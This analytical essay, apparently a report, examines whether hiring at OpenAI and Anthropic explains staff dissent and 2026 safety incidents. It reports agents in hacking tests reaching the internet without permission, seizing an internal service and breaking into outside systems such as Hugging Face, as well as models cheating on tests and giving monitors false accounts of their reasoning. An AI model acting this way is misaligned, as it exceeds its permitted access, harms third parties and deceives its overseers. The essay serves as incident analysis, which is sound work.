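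Pay is only one of the attractions. Researchers told Axios they care deeply about access to computing power, a say in what gets built and the freedom to use their preferred methods. Lilian Weng gave health as her reason for leaving Thinking Machines, the start-up she had co-founded, and reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. A recruiter described researchers' motives as partly money and partly "some ego about changing the world". Such ego could attract people to either side of the argument about caution, since someone may want to be remembered for building the technology or for preventing a disaster.

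Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares for employees other than the founders. These shares pay nothing and carry votes only on certain limited matters. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company allocates them almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity, so those who pledge a lot get more votes than those who keep everything. Generosity and caution are different traits, but the arrangement should at least keep some power away from people who joined only to get rich.

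### How new are the staff?

Most of Anthropic's employees joined after the company became rich and famous. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that half of them have been there less than about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026).

Kedrosky's estimate is plausible, based on a rough check against the company's accounts. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue per employee as $6.6 million over the last 12 months, up from $1.4 million the year before. It also reports revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up 1,206%, so revenue in the same months of 2025 was about $2.5 billion. Dividing that by $1.4 million gives about 1,800 employees, and including the missing quarter's revenue would raise the number somewhat. If Anthropic had around 2,000 employees in September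 2025 and 5,300 a year later, at least three in five joined during those 12 months.

Many of the newcomers don't build models. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which summarises Anthropic's own report on its workforce, says that technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of employees in a year, because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. Juniors' share of technical hires also fell, from 27% to 9%, as the technical teams relied more on Claude to write code and find bugs. Experienced recruits have probably already thought about the dangers of AI and may be harder to influence than graduates in their first job. If so, applicants' beliefs matter more to Anthropic than they used to.

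Fast growth can change a company's culture even if nobody leaves. Suppose 60% of a company's 1,000 employees would support delaying a profitable model for safety reasons. If the company then hires 4,000 people, of whom 30% would support the delay, overall support falls to 36%. It is unknown whether something like this has happened at Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a divide between true believers and people attracted by the share sale, and a bitter split with the safety movement that helped to create the company.

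### Who stays?

Anthropic's filing reports regrettable attrition of about 1% in the year to September 2026, according to Hindustan Times. All seven founders and more than three-quarters of the first 100 employees are still there. Amodei attributes this partly to shared values, and mentions two product team members who left and came back within two weeks.

The 1% figure is much less informative than it looks. Companies usually call a departure regrettable only if they wanted the person to stay, so a manager who was glad to see a persistent critic go wouldn't count that departure. Rapid growth also lowers the rate, because most of the staff had barely had time to become disillusioned. The year also ended shortly before a share sale that would make many of them rich, which gave them a good reason to put off resigning. On the day trading began, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus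 of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that employees would leave once they had their money.

Even if attrition really is low, a company can lose a large share of one kind of employee. If Anthropic averaged about 3,600 employees over the year, 1% is 36 people. If all 36 were among the 180 employees most worried about safety, a fifth of that group would have left. The published rate would be the same if nobody had left over safety.

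Figures published in May 2025 by SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, suggest that Anthropic was good at keeping people well before the share sale. They cover employees hired between 2021 and early 2023, and most of today's staff joined later.

| Company | Still there after two years | Engineers hired for each one lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) |
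| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 |

The hiring ratios come from Mint's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*, and the retention rates from TechRepublic. If 80% stay for two years, roughly one in ten leaves each year, about ten times the rate in Anthropic's filing. Anthropic's staff may have become much more loyal since then, or much less willing to give up their shares. But SignalFire counted all departures, so Anthropic may also have lost many people in 2026 whose departures it did not regret.

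SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, though retention rates can't show which motives drove the moves. The pattern is consistent with people who cared about safety moving to the company that talked about it most. Heather Doshay, a partner at SignalFire, said that candidates named Anthropic as their dream company more often than any other, and she credited its mission and culture. SignalFire's researchers attributed some of the movement to Anthropic being "the hot new startup". Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that engineers may simply go wherever the best model is at the time.

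### Open dissent

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so his decision probably cost him a lot of money. He took this large personal risk because he wanted the company to expose other people to less risk. Several colleagues then publicly endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) calls this a remarkable show of solidarity.

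More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition on "pacing the frontier", meaning slower development of the most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI together had roughly 10,000 to 13,000 employees. If the petition had close to 1,000 signatories, at most about one in ten employees of those two companies signed, and the share was lower still because some signatories worked at Google. The share may have been much higher among researchers, since salespeople probably had less interest in the petition.

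Some of the dissent seems to have worked. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California that would require independent audits. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. But executives had other reasons to change course, including a political backlash and a series of safety incidents. OpenAI said what it saw in its own technology drove its policy.

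One investor in OpenAI told Axios that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best scientists. Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026) notes that Anthropic's filing lists dependence on key staff among its risks. Employees with less bargaining power may be just as worried but say nothing. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three people for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which it said had broken the "deep level of trust" that safety requires. Curi takes the dismissals as a sign that the company's tolerance for dissent is limited. Even if they were unrelated to anyone's opinions, the dismissals may have made other employees more careful about what they say.

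In late November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their company could safely release its most capable internal models. The story, which Parekh (2026) describes in detail in *AI*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. They were worried because models that learn by trial and error were getting better at cheating on tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it.

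Management partly agreed. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes the company as saying it might slow down "even when it costs us". But according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some employees feared executives would put profit before safety. None of these accounts gives the number of employees who hold each view, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to speak to a reporter.

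### Hired, lost or persuaded?

The dissent could mean that the companies hired cautious people, since careless ones wouldn't complain. It could also mean that the companies are losing those people. Or the dissenters may have been fairly relaxed about risk when they joined and became more cautious because of what they saw at work.

Cautious hiring probably explains part of the dissent at Anthropic, whose founders and early staff came because they were worried about AI. It explains much less at OpenAI, where several of the most prominent safety researchers had left by mid-2024 and recruiters were asking for people who jump into the unknown. Yet employees of both companies voiced similar fears at about the same time in 2026. Hiring alone wouldn't explain that, so they were probably reacting to something the companies had in common.

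The obvious explanation for a change in attitudes at AI laboratories is the models themselves. Andrew Curran, who comments on AI, wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the laboratories began to shift in June, which he attributed to increasingly persistent models and to abilities seen in internal tests. IBTimes UK warns that this is personal experience rather than independent evidence. Parekh suggests that insiders might see things differently from everyone else because they can use models more heavily and before release. One research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes) in about 36 hours, on a model that nobody outside the company could buy. He estimates that a customer who used a $200-a-month plan to its limit would get about 3 million tokens in that time.

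Such evidence could matter a lot in the invented example, where the staff's median estimate was 3.9% because only optimists joined. Suppose they all see a test result that is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as it is if it isn't. Bayes' rule triples their odds, which raises the median to about 11%, slightly above the estimate of a typical outside researcher who hasn't seen the result. A company's staff can therefore be more worried than outsiders even if only optimists joined.

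Other shared causes are possible. The summer's security incidents made the news, so employees could have become alarmed without secret evidence. The petition may have shown employees that colleagues agreed with them, which would make it easier to voice worries they already had. Some of the Anthropic employees who spoke up may have felt freer to do so because they were about to become rich. Each of these would increase the number of dissenters even if the companies hired the same kinds of people, and the last two would do so even if employees' beliefs stayed the same.

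There is less evidence that the companies are losing their cautious staff. Coxon left, as did Leike and Sutskever before him, but three well-known resignations don't show how often cautious staff leave. The colleagues who endorsed Coxon's criticism were still at Anthropic when they did so. They may resign later if nothing changes, so a company that has many dissenters now could have few in a year. If the complaints stopped, an outsider wouldn't know whether the company had dealt with the problem or the critics had left.

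I think the most likely explanation for the timing is that employees changed their minds, in addition to some cautious hiring at Anthropic. But this depends heavily on anonymous sources and one commentator's impressions. The companies could find out by anonymously asking employees how dangerous they think the work is when they join, every year after that and when they leave. If newcomers were already worried, recruitment would explain the dissent. If the same people became more worried from one year to the next, the work or the news would have changed their minds. The answers would also show whether the most worried employees left soonest. Anthropic already surveys its staff and analyses employment records to study how AI changes their jobs, so it could easily add these questions.

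## Can the companies' safety failures be traced to whom they hired?

The best-documented security failures of 2026 happened during tests. A company tests how well a model can hack by giving it practice targets and switching off some of the safeguards it applies for customers. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing this way broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into other organisations' computers during similar tests. Anyone who thinks these companies recruit reckless people could cite both cases.

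A break-in can happen without a reckless employee. Hiring explains it only if someone at the company had a real choice and enough information to see that outsiders could get hurt. It must also be likely that a more careful person in the same job would have chosen differently, and that choice must have prevented or reduced the harm. Finally, the company must have been able to recruit such a person. If the employee was careful when she arrived and became careless after a year of deadlines, the fault lies with the job rather than the hiring.

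### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI's case is easier to test because the company has published the dates of several staff decisions. The table below draws on the technical report OpenAI released in August 2026.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident were unaware of the message board |
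| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were misusing an internal software service | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the service, which had crashed | Staff took it offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity linked to the same service | Responders began stopping the tests within six hours |

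The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so only the last response came too late to prevent the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Tolerance of third-party risk explains failing to act on a sign more naturally than it explains missing one.

OpenAI doesn't give the reasons for the advice of 27 June, which looks like a decision that a more careful person would have made differently. The on-call staff may have knowingly accepted a risk to outsiders, or they may have believed that the agents couldn't reach anyone outside. In the second case, to use Weber and colleagues' distinction, they would have perceived less danger rather than been more willing to accept it. Hacking tests are supposed to produce hacking, so suspicious activity during one is less alarming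 than it would be elsewhere. Stopping that test might not have prevented the break-in, which came out of tests that began in July. A pause would have helped if it had given someone time to work out what the agents were doing.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July fits the hiring explanation better. By then staff knew that agents had seized control of an internal service, and a cautious manager might have wanted to understand why before starting again. But the responders weren't careless in any ordinary sense. Within about a day they had revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weaknesses they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. They seem to have treated the event as a conventional security breach, which can be fixed by finding and closing the vulnerability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that nobody yet understood the wider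 implications of agents communicating and reaching the internet.

The team that noticed the problem in May is the hardest to judge, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the team told anyone. If it did and nothing followed, OpenAI had careful people but failed to use what they knew, as NASA did before the Challenger launch. If the team told no one, its members may have been tolerant of risk, or they may have thought the problem was just a curiosity.

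### Three chances to stop

A better argument for blaming recruitment is that OpenAI had several chances to intervene. Suppose, for illustration, that staff have three opportunities to halt a dangerous test, and that each time an ordinary employee halts it 30% of the time and a careful one 60% of the time. The chance that nobody halts the test is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, with ordinary staff and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6%, with careful staff. A moderate difference in temperament can therefore have a large effect over several decisions in a row.

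That calculation assumes that people understand the warnings. If there is only a one in three chance that they do, and nobody halts the test when they don't, the chance that the test continues is two-thirds plus a third of the earlier figure.

| Chance that nobody halts the test | Staff understand the warnings | One chance in three that they understand |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff | 34% | 78% |
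| Careful staff | 6% | 69% |

In this example, ordinary people who understand what they are seeing do much better than careful people who don't. OpenAI's account suggests that its staff's problem was closer to a lack of understanding, since the leaders handling the July incident hadn't grasped what a team in their own company had seen in May. However, the example understates the value of caution a little because it treats understanding as a matter of luck, when someone who worries about outsiders might ask more questions and so come to understand what is happening.

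OpenAI has since changed the rules for such decisions. In June, on-call staff could let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Now, when the monitoring system sends an alert of the highest severity, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also defining who can halt a test and who can approve restarting it. These changes should make a responder's temperament matter less, though a relaxed person may still decide too quickly that an alert is false.

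### Anthropic's unwatched tests

Anthropic's incidents involved no equivalent of the advice of 27 June. In its later assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents, all in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering records for an outside investigation.

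Nobody at Anthropic appears to have seen these incidents and let them continue, because nobody was looking for them. In a letter, US Rep. Casar's office points out that the company began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The office also complains that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the problem.

A more careful person might have insisted on checking that a test was sealed before starting it. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, and it now asks partners to make that check before every evaluation. It had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally used software to review only a sample of the records afterwards.

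This is hard to attribute to a general indifference to danger. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on a model after it saw signs of cheating. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month so staff could repair them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. All of this took time in a very competitive market. Yet Anthropic overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". People can accept delays for the sake of caution and still focus on the wrong danger, like the developers of the healthcare model who worried about bias and missed a more immediate danger.

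One of Anthropic's admissions does concern individual judgement. Automated monitors flagged some training tasks as faulty, for example because a model could earn a reward by cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false alarms, so the faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

These dismissals may have mattered a good deal. To find out, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that other models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Anthropic therefore suspects that faulty tasks contributed to the real incidents, though it doesn't think they were the only cause.

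If this account is right, a reviewer who dismissed a flag helped cause a break-in months later at a company she had never heard of. But she probably thought she was risking a slightly worse model, which is a research risk. Someone who would never knowingly endanger outsiders could have made the same decision, so hiring for caution about third parties might not have changed it. Hiring for patience with dull checking might have changed it, as might a better explanation of what the flags were for.

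Anthropic also revised its account of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation. After longer analysis, it concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that they were not. The company says it made the first claim too strongly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That haste is hard to call reckless, since a careful company should usually tell the public quickly.

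### What the investigators examined

None of the main official accounts blames recruitment. The table lists the causes they give.

| Account | Causes | Hiring or temperament |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards and monitoring that didn't cover these tests; tasks that may have been impossible; training that rewarded cheating; poor handling of early warnings | No mention |
| Anthropic | A partner's configuration mistake; reliance on one layer of defence; little live monitoring; training tasks produced faster than the company could vet them | No mention |

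This silence is weak evidence that hiring played no part. Both companies were explaining themselves to customers, regulators and the people whose systems their models had attacked, so they were unlikely to say they had hired reckless staff. An investigator who assumes good faith, as Kroll and colleagues advise, will also rarely find that someone's temperament was the problem.

The one independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident could not show whether hiring contributed to it. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI and agreed to answer seven questions, all about the agents (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were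 outside the scope.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. This is strong evidence that the design of the test mattered. It isn't evidence for or against the people who designed the test or let it run, because the investigators didn't study their decisions.

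METR's inquiry at Anthropic could go further. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to employees, who may share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks. Under a broader arrangement, six METR employees also have company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish their assessments of incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. With this access, investigators could ask who decided not to monitor the partner's tests, what that person knew and whether anyone objected. They could also show the same warnings to other employees and ask what they would have done, because replacing one person would have made little difference if nearly everyone would have carried on.

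### Too much to check

Anthropic's description of its work in the spring of 2026 suggests that an overloaded review process could also explain poor decisions. The company was producing training tasks faster than ever, its system for reviewing them was "under strain", and faults appeared faster than staff could remove them. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for some kind of problem.

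Careful people are especially valuable in such a situation, but they are easily overwhelmed. If a team produces three times as many tasks and the number of reviewers stays the same, each reviewer has a third of the time for each task. A conscientious reviewer has to delay the work, skim, or ask for help. Her choice depends partly on her character and partly on what her manager will accept. The link that Christian and colleagues found between work pressure and accidents probably holds here too.

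The pace seems to have increased since then. METR polled and interviewed Anthropic employees for a report published on 5 November. Those using the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, with a weaker model, staff had estimated half that. These are informal estimates by people who may be enthusiastic about their own product, and some of the extra output may be checks. But even a much smaller increase would leave each employee responsible for far more work that she hasn't examined herself.

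There is less first-hand evidence about working life at OpenAI during the incident. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine researchers there in some depth and called them forthcoming and collaborative during an unusually busy period. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice when they needed more data. This cooperation counts slightly against the idea that OpenAI's staff don't care about their mistakes. However, people usually behave well around outside investigators, and the nine may not have been the ones who let the tests continue.

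OpenAI says it is still examining the "process and operating practices" behind its response to the early warnings. It has also moved staff to security and safety work and delayed its largest planned training run, at what it calls significant cost. As at Anthropic, the same workforce became more cautious within weeks when its managers changed their priorities. This suggests that, at least in the short run, the companies' caution depended more on management than on their employees' fixed traits. The incidents may also have frightened people into being careful.

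### Different hiring norms, similar failures

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both broke into outside systems within about six months of each other, during tests of the same general kind. If OpenAI's preference for doers and Anthropic's screening for values largely determined how safely each company behaves, Anthropic should have avoided this kind of failure.

The fact that both companies had incidents weakens, but only slightly, the simple explanation that OpenAI had one because it hires bold people. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that careful hiring halves a company's risk of such an incident, and a 50% chance that it makes no difference. If careful hiring does halve the risk, the chance that both companies fail is half what it would be otherwise. Seeing both fail should therefore lower her confidence that careful hiring helps from 50% to 33%. She would be wrong to drop the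 idea altogether, because a company with half the risk of an incident can still have one.

Even that calculation assumes that the companies differ only in how they hire. Their staff may be more alike than their recruitment talks suggest, since both compete for the same small group of researchers and many engineers have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. The companies also train models in similar ways and remove safeguards to measure hacking ability, so a flaw in this shared approach could have caused failures at both, whatever their staff were like.

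Anthropic reports a similar problem in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the institute had deliberately let it access. The institute's employees work on preventing harm from AI and don't profit from a fast launch, so they are probably fairly cautious. But Anthropic had trained the model, so this isn't an independent test of whether cautious people have fewer accidents.

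Anthropic's four incidents aren't independent either, because they all came from one partner's misconfigured tests. They are better evidence of one mistake than of four separate lapses. A comparison between companies could have the same problem if they shared a contractor. But a shared contractor can't explain the whole similarity here, because OpenAI ran its agents' environment itself.

The details can support either side. Someone who already blamed OpenAI's culture of recruiting people who act first would emphasise that its staff saw warnings for weeks and kept testing, and that its incidents involved hundreds of agents working together, while Anthropic's involved single agents working alone. A critic of Anthropic would emphasise that it took about seven months to find its earliest incident, while OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face a week after the attack ended.

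It is also unclear how common these failures are at other companies. The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all major AI companies. That makes the cause less likely to be peculiar to one company's recruits. But the incidents may differ greatly in severity, and the count depends on how hard each company looks and how much it discloses. A company that searched no records would have no incidents to report and might therefore appear the safest. Anthropic missed the January incident when it first searched about 141,000 test records, and it later scanned roughly 481 million.

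### Do safety grades follow hiring norms?

Researchers can use outside ratings to judge a company's safety without waiting for an accident. The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank concerned with extreme risks, regularly publishes an AI Safety Index. For the summer 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts assessed nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

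NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+. No company earned an A in any category. Meta was fourth, xAI seventh and the French company Mistral last. NDTV gives two different positions for the Chinese company DeepSeek but places all three Chinese companies in the bottom half, which leaves second and third place for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

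The grades are only weak evidence for the hiring explanation. Anthropic says the most about screening for values and has the best grade, but only OpenAI and Anthropic state their hiring norms in enough detail to compare, and Anthropic would come out ahead of OpenAI half the time even if the grades had nothing to do with hiring. OpenAI also did better than most of the field while asking recruits to be fearless. Guessing the other seven companies' norms and then checking the guesses against their grades would be misleading, since the grades would influence the guesses.

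Whether a company answered the institute's survey fits the ranking better. The graders used public information and whatever the companies supplied. Four companies (xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral) didn't respond to the survey, and all four finished in the bottom five. If the ranking were random, that would happen about 4% of the time. Secretive companies may be less safe, but they may also lose marks because the graders can't see what they do. Mistral says the index doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify.

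The ranking also changes faster than a workforce usually does. Meta has risen two places since the previous edition, and xAI has fallen three. Rapid hiring could contribute, but new policies and disclosures are a more likely explanation.

The grades may not measure the kind of safety that failed in 2026 either. When Anthropic received the highest grade, at least one of its models had already broken into an outside system. The graders could hardly have lowered the company's grade for a break-in that it hadn't discovered itself.

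Even if future editions showed a close match between hiring norms and grades across all nine companies, it would be unclear whether the hiring norms caused the grades. A high grade can attract careful applicants, as Anthropic's safety reputation seems to have attracted Leike. Founders who worry about AI may also both write strict safety policies and add safety questions to interviews, so the two would be correlated even if the interviews didn't affect who got hired.

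## Can an interview detect caution or risk tolerance?

A safety question in an interview affects who gets hired only if careful candidates answer it differently from careless ones and the interviewer notices. Decades of psychological research show that the better interviews and tests predict how well people will do their jobs. Whether they can predict caution is much less clear, partly because applicants to AI companies have a strong reason to sound careful.

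### What the tests predict

The validity of a selection measure is the correlation between candidates' scores and whatever the employer wants to predict. It is hard to estimate because an employer never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed. If everyone it hired did well in the interview, their scores will be close together, and the interview will seem to predict less accurately than it does among all applicants. Psychologists call this problem range restriction, and they raise their estimates to correct for it.

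Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that the field had raised its estimates of validity too far. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that about 80% of the studies tested current employees. These employees had almost always been hired by a method other than the one being studied, so the results usually needed little correction. Earlier reviews still applied the large correction that suits studies of applicants. The table compares the revised estimates with Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 estimates.

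| Measure | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, revised estimate | Value that about 90% of settings exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

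In a structured interview, interviewers ask all candidates the same questions and score the answers by a fixed standard. In newer data, the figure for cognitive tests is even lower, at 0.23, though some psychologists dispute the size of the reduction.

All these figures are for overall job performance. An engineer who delays a launch may get a worse rating from her manager, so a measure could do well in this table and still favour people who never delay anything. The 0.42 for structured interviews doesn't transfer to interviews about values either. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), a commentary on the second article, points out that a method is not the same as the trait it measures. The 0.42 is an average across interviews on whatever employers chose to ask about, which could be anything from databases to conscience.

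Rare disasters are even harder to predict. If ten of 10,000 applicants would one day do something catastrophic, a test that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would be far better than any in the table. It would flag nine dangerous applicants and 999 harmless ones. An employer that rejected everyone flagged would turn away 111 harmless people for every dangerous one, and would probably never see enough disasters to find out whether the test worked.

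### How much a modest measure helps

Everyday caution, such as reporting a fault when a deadline is close, is common enough for an interview to have a chance of detecting it. Nobody has published the correlation between culture-interview scores and caution, so assume it is 0.3 and that both follow a bell curve. The 10% of candidates with the highest scores are on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean score. Their average caution is therefore

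0.3 × 1.755 = 0.53

standard deviations above that of all applicants. If coaching cuts the correlation to 0.1, the gain falls to 0.18. About 71 of every 100 people selected would be more careful than the typical applicant in the first case, and about 57 in the second. A random choice would give 50.

A company may care more about avoiding the most reckless people than about how careful its hires are on average. With a correlation of 0.3, only about 1.2% of those selected would come from the least careful 5% of applicants. With a correlation of 0.1, about 3.4% would.

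These gains assume that the company can be extremely selective about caution. It also needs people who can train models, so it will have to let many more candidates through the caution screen.

| Share of candidates who pass | Gain in average caution, correlation 0.3 | Gain in average caution, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Failing Anthropic's culture interview all but ends a candidate's chances, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, which relays reporting from Bloomberg Businessweek. But if four out of five candidates pass, even a fairly accurate interview makes the staff only slightly more careful.

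### Rehearsed answers

Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if its stock went to zero, but candidates don't own any, unlike their future colleagues. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the price of the November share sale, though hundreds of very rich early employees pull that average up. Xataka's *En las entrevistas de Anthropic preguntan qué harías* argues that saying yes is easy in an interview but harder when the shares are trading and OpenAI is offering double.

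Suppose that 30 of 100 candidates would accept the loss and say so. Of the other 70, half admit they would mind and half pretend they wouldn't. If the company rejects everyone who admits to minding, 65 candidates remain, and the share who would accept the loss rises from 30% to 46%. But the company has rejected only honest people, so the share who lied to the interviewer rises from 35% to 54%. For a company that relies on its staff to report problems truthfully, that harm outweighs the benefit.

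Candidates can also find out what the interviewer wants to hear. The stock question has been in the news since August 2026, and some applicants pay for private coaching or mock interviews. The Decoder puts the average cost at $4,600 and reports that current OpenAI and Anthropic employees do the coaching anonymously. Aline Lerner, founder of the interview preparation company Interviewing.io, told Bloomberg, as quoted by Axios, that it makes sense to spend a few thousand dollars to raise one's salary by $200,000. At the average price, coaching pays for itself within a year if it increases the chance of such a raise by 2.3 percentage points.

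Much of this coaching is probably technical, and practice for a coding test can make someone a better programmer. Sackett and colleagues see candidates' ability to improve with effort as an advantage of work samples and knowledge tests. But practising for a question about values improves the candidate's answer without changing their values.

The damage depends on how good the coaching is. If coached candidates' answers vary as much as other people's but are unrelated to their caution, two-thirds of candidates would need coaching before the correlation fell from 0.3 to 0.1. Perfect coaching would do much more damage. If just 10% of applicants learned to give the ideal answer, they would fill every place in the top 10%, and the interview would not help select for caution unless coached people happened to be more careful than others. Xataka suggests they may be less careful, because someone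 who spends a fortune preparing for a culture interview is probably there for the money. That is a little unfair, because a person who believes in the mission might also pay for a better chance of joining.

Anthropic bans AI tools in live interviews unless it says otherwise. This stops candidates from reading out a chatbot's answer, but they can still rehearse with one beforehand. *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), a second-hand account on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes a better defence. When a candidate describes a past dilemma, interviewers keep asking what the candidate thought and chose. They welcome signs of real struggle and give a lot of credit for well-reasoned criticism of Anthropic. Now that candidates know such criticism scores well, coaches can supply that too, but they can't anticipate every follow-up question.

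Structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones, which is a reason to replace Anthropic's suggested questions with a fixed script. But a fixed script is easier to leak. A company could fix the scoring and the kind of incident it asks about, and let the interviewer choose the follow-up questions.

### Questions that work without detecting anything

A question about values might be useful even if interviewers couldn't tell true answers from false ones, because some people will dislike it enough to stay away. A researcher who mainly wants to get rich may hear about the stock question, decide he wouldn't enjoy the company, and go to a rival. He loses little if the rival pays as well, so the question should work best on people with several offers and hardly at all on someone whose only chance of a fortune is at Anthropic. Axios reports that Anthropic doesn't negotiate pay,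 which may put off more people who mainly want to get rich than any question about their feelings.

Recruits also learn from the question, before they own any shares, that the company might halt its work. An employee who later argues for a halt can remind her manager that the company asked her to accept one. Anthropic's chief executive makes a similar promise publicly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

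He also tries to use recruitment to influence other companies. When candidates join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and the companies may have had other reasons to change.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates who need to seem a cultural fit will cite whatever practice Anthropic is known for, giving the rival a false impression of what attracts researchers. Amodei makes his request only after the candidate has accepted, so the job no longer depends on the answer, though a new employee may still want to please the chief executive. Even insincere answers could lead a rival to adopt a good practice.

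But recruits will stop believing in a norm if the company doesn't follow it. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. If staff see the company pass up several good opportunities to slow down, they will treat the stock question as a formality.

### Evidence that costs something

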